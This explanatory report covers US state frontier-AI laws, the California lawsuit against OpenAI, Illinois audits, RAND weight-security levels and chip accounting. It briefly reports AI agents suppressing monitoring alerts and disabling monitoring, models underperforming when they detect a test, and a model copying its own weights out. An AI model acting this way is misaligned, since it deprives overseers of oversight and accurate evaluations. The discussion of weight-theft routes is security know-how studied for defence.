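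The Attorney General's office, the only body that can seek fines under SB 53, would not say whether it was investigating. No fine under the law had become public by early December.

The complaint shows the best feature of SB 53: it makes a company's published promises enforceable. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. But companies write the promises themselves, and a court may find it hard to punish a company for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence, so developers have a reason to write vaguely. They can also loosen their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarized SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

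The Hugging Face break-in led Attorney General Rob Bonta to open a formal investigation and, at the end of September, to subpoena OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

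CBS News reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53. The break-in probably was not a critical safety incident. No one died, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and the part of the definition about deception might not apply. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

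The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its own framework or fails to file a report. In the OpenAI case, the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state has also asked for monitoring and secure test environments. California therefore has some power to compel a change, but it has to persuade a court first, and in this case it acted only after the harm.

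In the complaint, Bonta says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency". The state's transparency law had been in force for more than ten months by then. Bonta also points out that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, much like the model in the example above.

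### The offices in charge

California and Illinois have frontier AI developers report to state emergency agencies, while New York has them report to the department that supervises banks and insurers. California's agency, the Office of Emergency Services, mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. Emergency agencies are used to receiving urgent reports at night, and financial regulators often read confidential documents from wealthy companies, but neither has much experience testing software for dangerous abilities.

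None of the three laws sets a minimum number of staff or requires an office to employ anyone who can evaluate a model. New York and Illinois can pay for such people because they divide the cost of administering the law among the large developers, but California's law has no such charge.

There are some signs that California is hiring. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Bonta's office is building expertise through a new programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Lawyers who read a framework closely may be enough to catch a missing document or a false statement, but they can't tell whether a company's tests were sound.

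The federal government might also override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The IAPP reports that the order relies on lawsuits by the US Department of Justice and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

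Each of the three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

### Why honest disclosure is not enough

A company can obey a disclosure law and still be reckless. Suppose its framework says it will delay a model only if the model can guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Its tests show that the new model can't do this but would greatly help a trained biologist. The company publishes an accurate summary and releases the model the same day. It has complied with SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for any of its ten topics.

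Outsiders also can't check most of what a company says. "We tested the model and found no unacceptable risk" might describe three months of work by experts or one afternoon with poor prompts. The company can redact details that would show the difference if they are trade secrets or could help an attacker, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to see it. The Attorney General can issue a subpoena, but needs some reason to suspect a problem.

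In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that companies have good reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, and add that interpreting them takes expertise. Publishing more would therefore be of limited help. They propose that, as in other industries, independent auditors examine the private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

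### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports, including the rule that it follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and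 take no copies.

The auditor then writes a report that describes any material failures, recommends improvements and explains the audit method. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that skips the audit can be fined in the same way as one that violates its framework.

These audits should catch some things that disclosure misses. If a framework promises two weeks of testing by outside biologists, the auditor can ask for the contracts and the results. A company that knows an auditor will check is less likely to cut the testing short.

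The law has two weaknesses. If a company fully follows a weak framework, the auditor must report that it complied. The state also receives only the redacted report, even though it could withhold the full one from public records requests. The redactions may be reasonable for the public, but they make it harder for Illinois officials to judge whether the audit was thorough. By contrast, companies that follow the EU's Code give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports almost unredacted.

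### What different audits can establish

Passing an audit can mean very different things, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives in its conclusions, not how safe the company is.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at a particular system | Whether claims about that system fit the evidence supplied | Whether the company left something out, or has problems elsewhere |
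| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | Whether the company's practices broadly match its claims | Whether the company has deceived the auditor skilfully |
| AAL-3 (not yet feasible) | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Whether the claims hold up with little need for trust | That no significant deception has occurred |
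| AAL-4 (not yet feasible) | Verifies enough to make significant deception impossible to hide | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | That the models are safe, if the available tests are poor |

Brundage and colleagues rate current best practice as AAL-1. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. The top two levels still need technical research.

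An Illinois audit would probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The auditor would look at the whole company and see private documents, as at AAL-2, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. A determined company could hide a bad result from an auditor who reads only what the company provides.

Even an audit at AAL-4, the highest level, would not make up for weak tests. The auditor could confirm that a company ran every evaluation it described and reported the scores truthfully. The company might still be wrong about what its model can do, for example because the model detected that it was being tested and scored below its actual ability.

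Audits also go out of date quickly. An Illinois auditor could finish a report in March on a model that the company replaces in May. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically check things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the parts that change fastest.

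### Who audits, and who pays

Illinois will need few audits, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. At one audit per company each year, a few good firms could do the work. Finding qualified people will be harder, because a thorough audit needs experts in biological weapons, hacking, model behaviour and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues expect that some auditors will have to form consortia to cover all these fields.

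The AI companies compete for the same experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors, but Illinois doesn't require them.

Illinois's competence requirement for auditors is also weak. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm might meet this condition with a couple of consultants. Nobody accredits the auditors, and the state does not approve the company's choice of auditor.

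The Illinois law bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The law also does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the company other services. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

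Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain business from its proposals. But the proposals on independence would mostly restrict those organisations, which makes these proposals easier to trust.

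New York and Illinois will both collect money from large developers to run their offices, and they could collect auditors' fees the same way. The state would then choose the auditor, who would have less reason to please the company. But the state would need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

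## Security levels for protecting model weights

Tests, safety frameworks and recall powers protect the public only while the developer controls every copy of a model's weights. Disclosure laws and the EU's Code apply to developers, but a thief who copies the weights can ignore them and run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. If the European Commission then ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the stolen copy would keep working.

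Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND also counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral AI.

### RAND's five levels

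RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists in national security. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking in with guns, and attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. Some are cheap, and anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

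The experts also judged how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. They thought eight of the methods were probably out of reach for criminals and company insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND then defined each security level by the class of attacker that a laboratory could withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added defences |
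| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
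| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes the defences of the levels below it. A layer of defence counts as independent only if the security team believes it would still work after all the others had failed. A laboratory needs several independent layers because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

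Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A laboratory with excellent encryption can still have its model stolen if a researcher leaves a copy on a badly protected server.

RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about state attackers. Their views ranged from SL3 defences being enough to stop everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

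RAND also says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own assessment unless someone else has checked it.

### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. A spy could bribe, threaten or deceive any of these people. The spy could also hide their link to a foreign government and tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping would slow it down.

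Some of RAND's experts thought a model could not be secure unless the number of people with access to its weights fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A company can avoid much of this conflict by giving most researchers a narrow interface, through which they send inputs to the model and receive its answers without reading the weights. The security team has to design the interface carefully, because even a function that returns one weight per request would let a program rebuild the whole model by calling it billions of times.

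The second defence is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but the computer must decrypt the file to use it, and an attacker who controls the computer can then copy it. With "confidential computing", a protected area of the chip creates the key and never releases it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them inside that area, runs only code the company has approved and signed, and outputs only the model's answer. An attacker who takes over the rest of the server can copy only the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.

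RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for ordinary use on AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still had gaps two years later. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. New hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories need to ask chip companies for them well in advance.

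The third defence limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the only outbound connection carries one megabit (a million bits) per second. Copying the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The security team would have about three months to notice the theft, and the limit would slow the thief even if every alarm failed.

But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a copy can work well with only 4 bits per weight, which would make it a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original. Many models also consist of specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

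Its own example of a limit for SL4 is much stricter than one megabit per second. The total leaving the protected system in a year, over all network connections, would be no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year:

| What the thief copies | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 5% of the weights per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full model (1,000 GB) | 93 days | 20 years |
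| A 4-bit version (250 GB) | 23 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version (62.5 GB) | 6 days | 15 months |

The same limit slows down legitimate users. At 5 per cent a year, the model could send out only about 270 words per second, enough for a handful of customers at a time. Even one megabit per second would serve only a few hundred. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would harm legitimate use. For a large public service, it seems they would. Limits are much more practical for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because such a model has fewer users, who can keep most of their data inside the protected system.

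Limits on a network connection cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so a laboratory also needs guards and searches. Nor can they prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the original's answers to customers.

### Office systems and weight storage

A company's payroll and messaging systems have to connect to the internet and to many suppliers, while its weights can be stored on separate servers with few connections. A breach of the office systems is therefore weak evidence about how well the company protects its weights. It can still help a thief, who could learn from internal messages who has access to the weights and guess from salary records who might take a bribe. Attackers often start with an easy target and use what they find there to reach a harder one. In one case RAND describes, the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass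 began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer.

### Gaps in data-centre standards

Many companies follow general security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single company. It found that the standards are effective in the environments they were written for but leave several gaps in this one.

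One gap in existing standards concerns checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a company saves regularly during training so that it can restart after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A training run can last for months, and one that saved a checkpoint every six hours for three months would produce about 360. A thief might need only one of the last few. Existing standards treat checkpoints much like any other backup and set too few rules on who may read or alter them. The foundation recommends that companies protect checkpoint storage as strongly as their most sensitive systems.

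Intrusions are also harder to detect in a training cluster. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a network, but most of a cluster's data moves between its own chips, at rates that may be too high to inspect. If the tools raise an alarm, stopping the training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to let it continue.

The standards rarely cover electromagnetic leaks outside classified government sites. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct the data being processed. A criminal gang probably wouldn't try this on an AI company, but a foreign intelligence agency might. The foundation also worries about the small controllers that let staff restart and update servers remotely, because an attacker who took over the network connecting them could spread through the whole cluster.

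It recommends adding an "overlay" to an existing standard. An overlay keeps the original rules and states what to change or add for a particular use, so companies that already follow the standard don't have to start again.

NIST has begun similar work. It published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July and took comments until 25 September. Companies do not have to follow it, but the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's security publications often end up in government contracts. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to a related project, so a laboratory could follow it closely and still be vulnerable to a bribed technician.

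### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Its participants include chip providers, data-centre operators and decision-makers from AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53. The standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, several years and skills well ahead of public knowledge. The EU's Code, by comparison, assumes about ten professionals with up to €1 million.

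By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. It is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

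Under the draft, the company would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building and with a hardware limit on outgoing data. The enclaves would be part of a larger private network with no outside connection. Researchers could experiment fairly freely on that network, but nobody could run code inside an enclave until the company had tested and signed it. The rooms would follow the construction rules for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks, double doors that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

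The task force says it has not solved some of the hardest problems. It does not know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. It is unsure whether long-distance links between data centres can ever be secure against a state, and without them a company might be unable to train one model across several sites. It also doubts that private background checks are good enough, because a company can interview an applicant's references but cannot search intelligence files. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company monitors its staff.

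RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running trained models at SL5, using devices that let data travel in only one direction. The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security included a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard". An SL3 standard may be more useful in the short term, because many more companies could meet it.

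Like weights, the techniques that make models better are valuable secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to these techniques and lists 44 ways to steal them. An employee can reveal an important technique in a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it.

### What companies say they do

Frontier developers describe their security mostly in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, based on information from its member companies, recommends encrypting weights, giving people only the access they need, and requiring two administrators to approve critical actions. RAND places these measures at SL1 to SL3. The brief does not say that any member has reached a particular level.

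Anthropic gave more detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying that its new security measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and included early limits on outgoing data. This sounds close to SL3. In its July 2026 report on techniques, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which suggests that even specialists don't know for certain.

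Several security leaders from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement suggests the companies take state attackers seriously, but does not commit them to building anything.

### When the model is the attacker

A model could also try to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. Thiergart and colleagues count this as an insider threat and say defences against spies would stop much of it. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending it. They have left measures designed specifically against disloyal models to later versions of the standard.

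American agencies have started with guidance on what to do when a model gets past its controls. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices address incidents in which the AI itself is the source, rather than someone attacking a computer system, according to the National Law Review. Companies that ignore them face no direct penalty, although courts and insurers may come to treat following them as a sign of reasonable care.

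### Cost and slower research

RAND suggests that a company at SL3 should have a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of its staff if that is more. At SL4 it would need about 100 people. Lost time would probably be a greater burden than staffing. For example, any change at SL4 to the code that controls access to the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that several people could review it. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside components, and the company would have to secure it or write its own.

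Safety research would suffer too. Many tools for studying a model's internal workings need full access to the weights, which even SL3 forbids in ordinary use. Researchers could still work in an isolated room, but more slowly and in smaller numbers. Better protection against theft could therefore leave a company knowing less about how its own model behaves.

Strict security can also hinder regulators. RAND's SL4 measures never allow outsiders access to the weights, but the European Commission can ask a developer for that access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs during testing, although they help to catch thieves. As a reasonable compromise, officials could test the model inside the company's protected system, with private logs but the usual hardware limit on outgoing data. They could then run any test they liked, and nobody could take the model out of the system.

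A company suffers only part of the harm if a terrorist group uses its stolen model, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing theft. It may also fear falling behind competitors that accept weaker security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. Public money would be easier to justify for SL5 than for SL2, because few companies are likely to pay for a defence against a foreign intelligence agency by themselves.

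### Open-weight models

RAND's security levels do not cover models whose developers have published the weights, because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. RAND says developers should consider a model's risks before publishing its weights, since they cannot reverse the decision.

A security standard needs a rule about which models it covers. If it covered only models kept private, a developer could avoid its requirements by publishing the weights, which would be worse for security than a theft. A regulator could prevent this by first testing models for dangerous abilities, then using the same threshold to require protection against theft and to prohibit publication, since a model dangerous enough to need SL4 protection should not be available to download.

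A private model that is barely better than a public one needs little protection. The most important models to protect are those well ahead of anything public, including ones that a company uses internally and has not announced.

### Who can check

An inspector can use documents to check some parts of a security standard, such as the number of people with access. For the higher levels, the inspector would need to know how the defences work. The company can't publish those details, because they would help an attacker. RAND recommends that laboratories at SL4 treat much of this information as secret, and hide some monitoring systems even from most of their own staff. The public would therefore have to rely on the inspector's conclusion.

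The SL5 draft currently lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably doesn't, since the security chief works for the company and may know less than the attacker. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an inspector who had read only public reports would underestimate what states can do.

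Governments with strong intelligence agencies have that information, but they share it only with people who have security clearances. An official in California's emergency agency could check locks and read policies, but would need clearance and help from an agency such as the NSA to judge a defence against foreign spies. The EU's AI Office would find this even harder, because the US government is unlikely to give European inspectors its best intelligence or let them study an American laboratory's defences. So for the highest security levels, the inspector almost has to be the laboratory's own government.

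Such an inspector could learn a lot by trying to steal the weights. RAND recommends attacks by expert teams, as well as software inside the protected system that constantly tries to send data out. As with tests of models, a failed attempt would prove less than a successful one, because a real attacker might have more time or know of a flaw the testers missed.

The government could then publish a certificate that gave the security level, the date and who did the testing, without describing the defences. Other countries would have to take it on trust, and they might reasonably hesitate, because a government that inspects a laboratory also learns how to break into it. RAND warns that companies are harder to protect where intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. China would have to trust the NSA to accept an American certificate, and the United States would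 have to trust the Chinese agencies that its own laboratories are trying to keep out.

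## Counting AI chips in data centres

Chip accounting may be the part of a frontier AI standard that governments could most easily check in one another's countries. Counting a laboratory's chips reveals much less than inspecting its defences, because an inspector can confirm that a chip is in its rack without seeing the model it runs. A rival government would find it hard to inspect the defences without also learning how to break in. Many proposals for chip accounting borrow from nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors have checked stocks of uranium and plutonium since the 1960s.

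### Why chips can be counted

AI chips are easier to track than software because they have to be made, shipped and plugged in, while anyone with access to a program can copy it in minutes, possibly without leaving a trace. Very few companies can make AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, reports that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry could ignore almost all the chips in phones, laptops and cars.

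Frontier training also takes a lot of chips at once. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A developer would need about 3,200 of these chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 32,000 to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. Inspectors can use these figures to judge how serious a loss is, because one missing chip is probably a clerical error, but someone with 3,200 could train a model that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk.

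### What a standard would require

A chip-accounting standard would need six parts:

1. Scope. The standard sets a performance level above which a chip counts, and raises it as old chips become unimportant.
2. A common unit. Operators convert different chips into one measure of computing power.
3. Identity. The maker gives each chip a serial number and enters it in a registry with the name of the first buyer.
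4. Changes. Whoever holds a chip reports when it moves, changes hands, fails or goes for scrap.
5. Declarations. Every few months, each data centre lists the chips it holds, and the registry compares the list with the reported changes.
6. Inspection. Inspectors pick serial numbers from the list at random and ask to see those chips.

Chip accounting has to cover more than the chips sold for data centres. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found AD102 processors among the Nvidia hardware smuggled through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia uses the AD102 in both gaming cards and servers.

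Two units are commonly used to compare AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows the research group Epoch AI in using "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. American export rules use "total processing performance" (TPP), which is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Both units leave out memory and the links between chips, so two chips with the same score can perform very differently in training. A registry should therefore record how many chips of each model a site holds, and these counts can be converted to either unit afterwards.

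Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory, which identifies the chip better than a printed serial number because a label is easy to copy. An inspector could send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with the key, and check the signature against Nvidia's records. This would also stop a company from borrowing chips from another site for the day of the inspection, because the borrowed chips would sign with the wrong keys.

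The obvious excuse for a missing chip is that it broke, so the standard needs careful rules for failed chips. It could require the operator to keep a failed chip until an inspector has seen it, or require the manufacturer to confirm that it received the chip back under warranty.

### The nuclear model

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's model agreement, from the early 1970s, requires each of these states to run its own accounting system. Every facility records what it receives, ships, loses and holds. A national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the reports with the material.

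The IAEA has also defined a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly enough to make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). Inspectors plan their sampling so that they would probably notice the loss of that much. A chip standard could use 3,200 H100s as its significant quantity.

Malaysia would have trouble meeting even the first requirement, a national accounting system. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the country had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, of which 55 had begun operating. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. He told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

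Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. But data centres would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls, and the government does not expect to introduce the bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia currently has no complete national record of AI chips for an international inspector to verify.

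### Belfield's proposed agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues want would certify countries, as ICAO audits do. Belfield's agency would also write shared safeguards and help its members benefit from AI.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would play the part of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would build up to this in stages:

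- They would start with a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- They would then add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, the last holder on record would have to answer for it, so every seller would have a reason to check the buyer. Random audits would test the record.
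- Next, they would require security features on the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm their location.
- Finally, they would withhold chips from countries outside the agency's regime.

AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones could not rely on its existing stock for long. Cutting off access is a stronger penalty than the import ban that Trager and colleagues suggest, because chips, unlike software, have to pass through customs.

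The penalty would work least well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States is home to Nvidia, so other countries could hardly cut off its chip supply. China already faces US export controls and is expanding its own production. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely, partly because the United States and its allies worry about Chinese espionage.

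The nuclear precedent has the same weakness. The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and the IAEA inspects only the sites those five offer. The IAEA has never had to account for everything either country holds, but a useful chip agency would have to do that for chips.

The IAEA also took a long time to become effective. Governments founded it in 1957, and its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. The model agreement that most inspections are now based on came more than a decade later.

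### How many chips to check

Suppose a registry lists N chips at a data centre and d of them are missing. An inspector who picks one serial number at random has a d/N chance of picking a missing chip. After n random picks, the chance of having found at least one is about

1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ.

The real figure is slightly higher, because an inspector wouldn't check the same chip twice.

If someone has removed 3,200 chips from a site that lists 100,000, then 3.2 per cent are missing. With 92 checks, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.968⁹² ≈ 0.95. Small thefts are much harder to detect:

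| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 (enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days) | 2 | 8 |
| 3,200 (enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days) | 21 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 298 |
| 100 | 690 | 3,000 |

At five minutes per chip, one inspector could do 92 checks in a working day, while 3,000 checks would take more than six weeks.

A patient thief might therefore take 100 chips from each of 32 such sites. Inspectors could still catch this without doing 3,000 checks at every site. With 94 checks at each, or about 3,000 in total, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing chip somewhere. But somebody has to combine the results, which is easy for one regulator with all 32 sites in its own country and hard if the sites are in ten countries that don't share records. This difficulty is the best practical argument for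 an international agency.

A gap in the records isn't proof of theft, since an engineer may have replaced a failed chip and forgotten to report it. At an honest site, 92 checks would find at least one error 37 per cent of the time if the records were wrong for one chip in 200. Inspectors need time to trace each discrepancy, and a rule for when to check more chips.

The formula also assumes that the company can't put the missing chips back before the inspector arrives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a US bill on chip tracking because it requires only "periodic" audits, which a company could predict. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

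### What a perfect count would miss

In 2025 four engineers reportedly flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur carrying hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers, with at most 2,400 Nvidia chips, in a Malaysian data centre, according to Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. If the chips were H100s, the engineers could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about four months. An inspector who counted the chips might have found nothing wrong, because they could all have been where their owner said they were.

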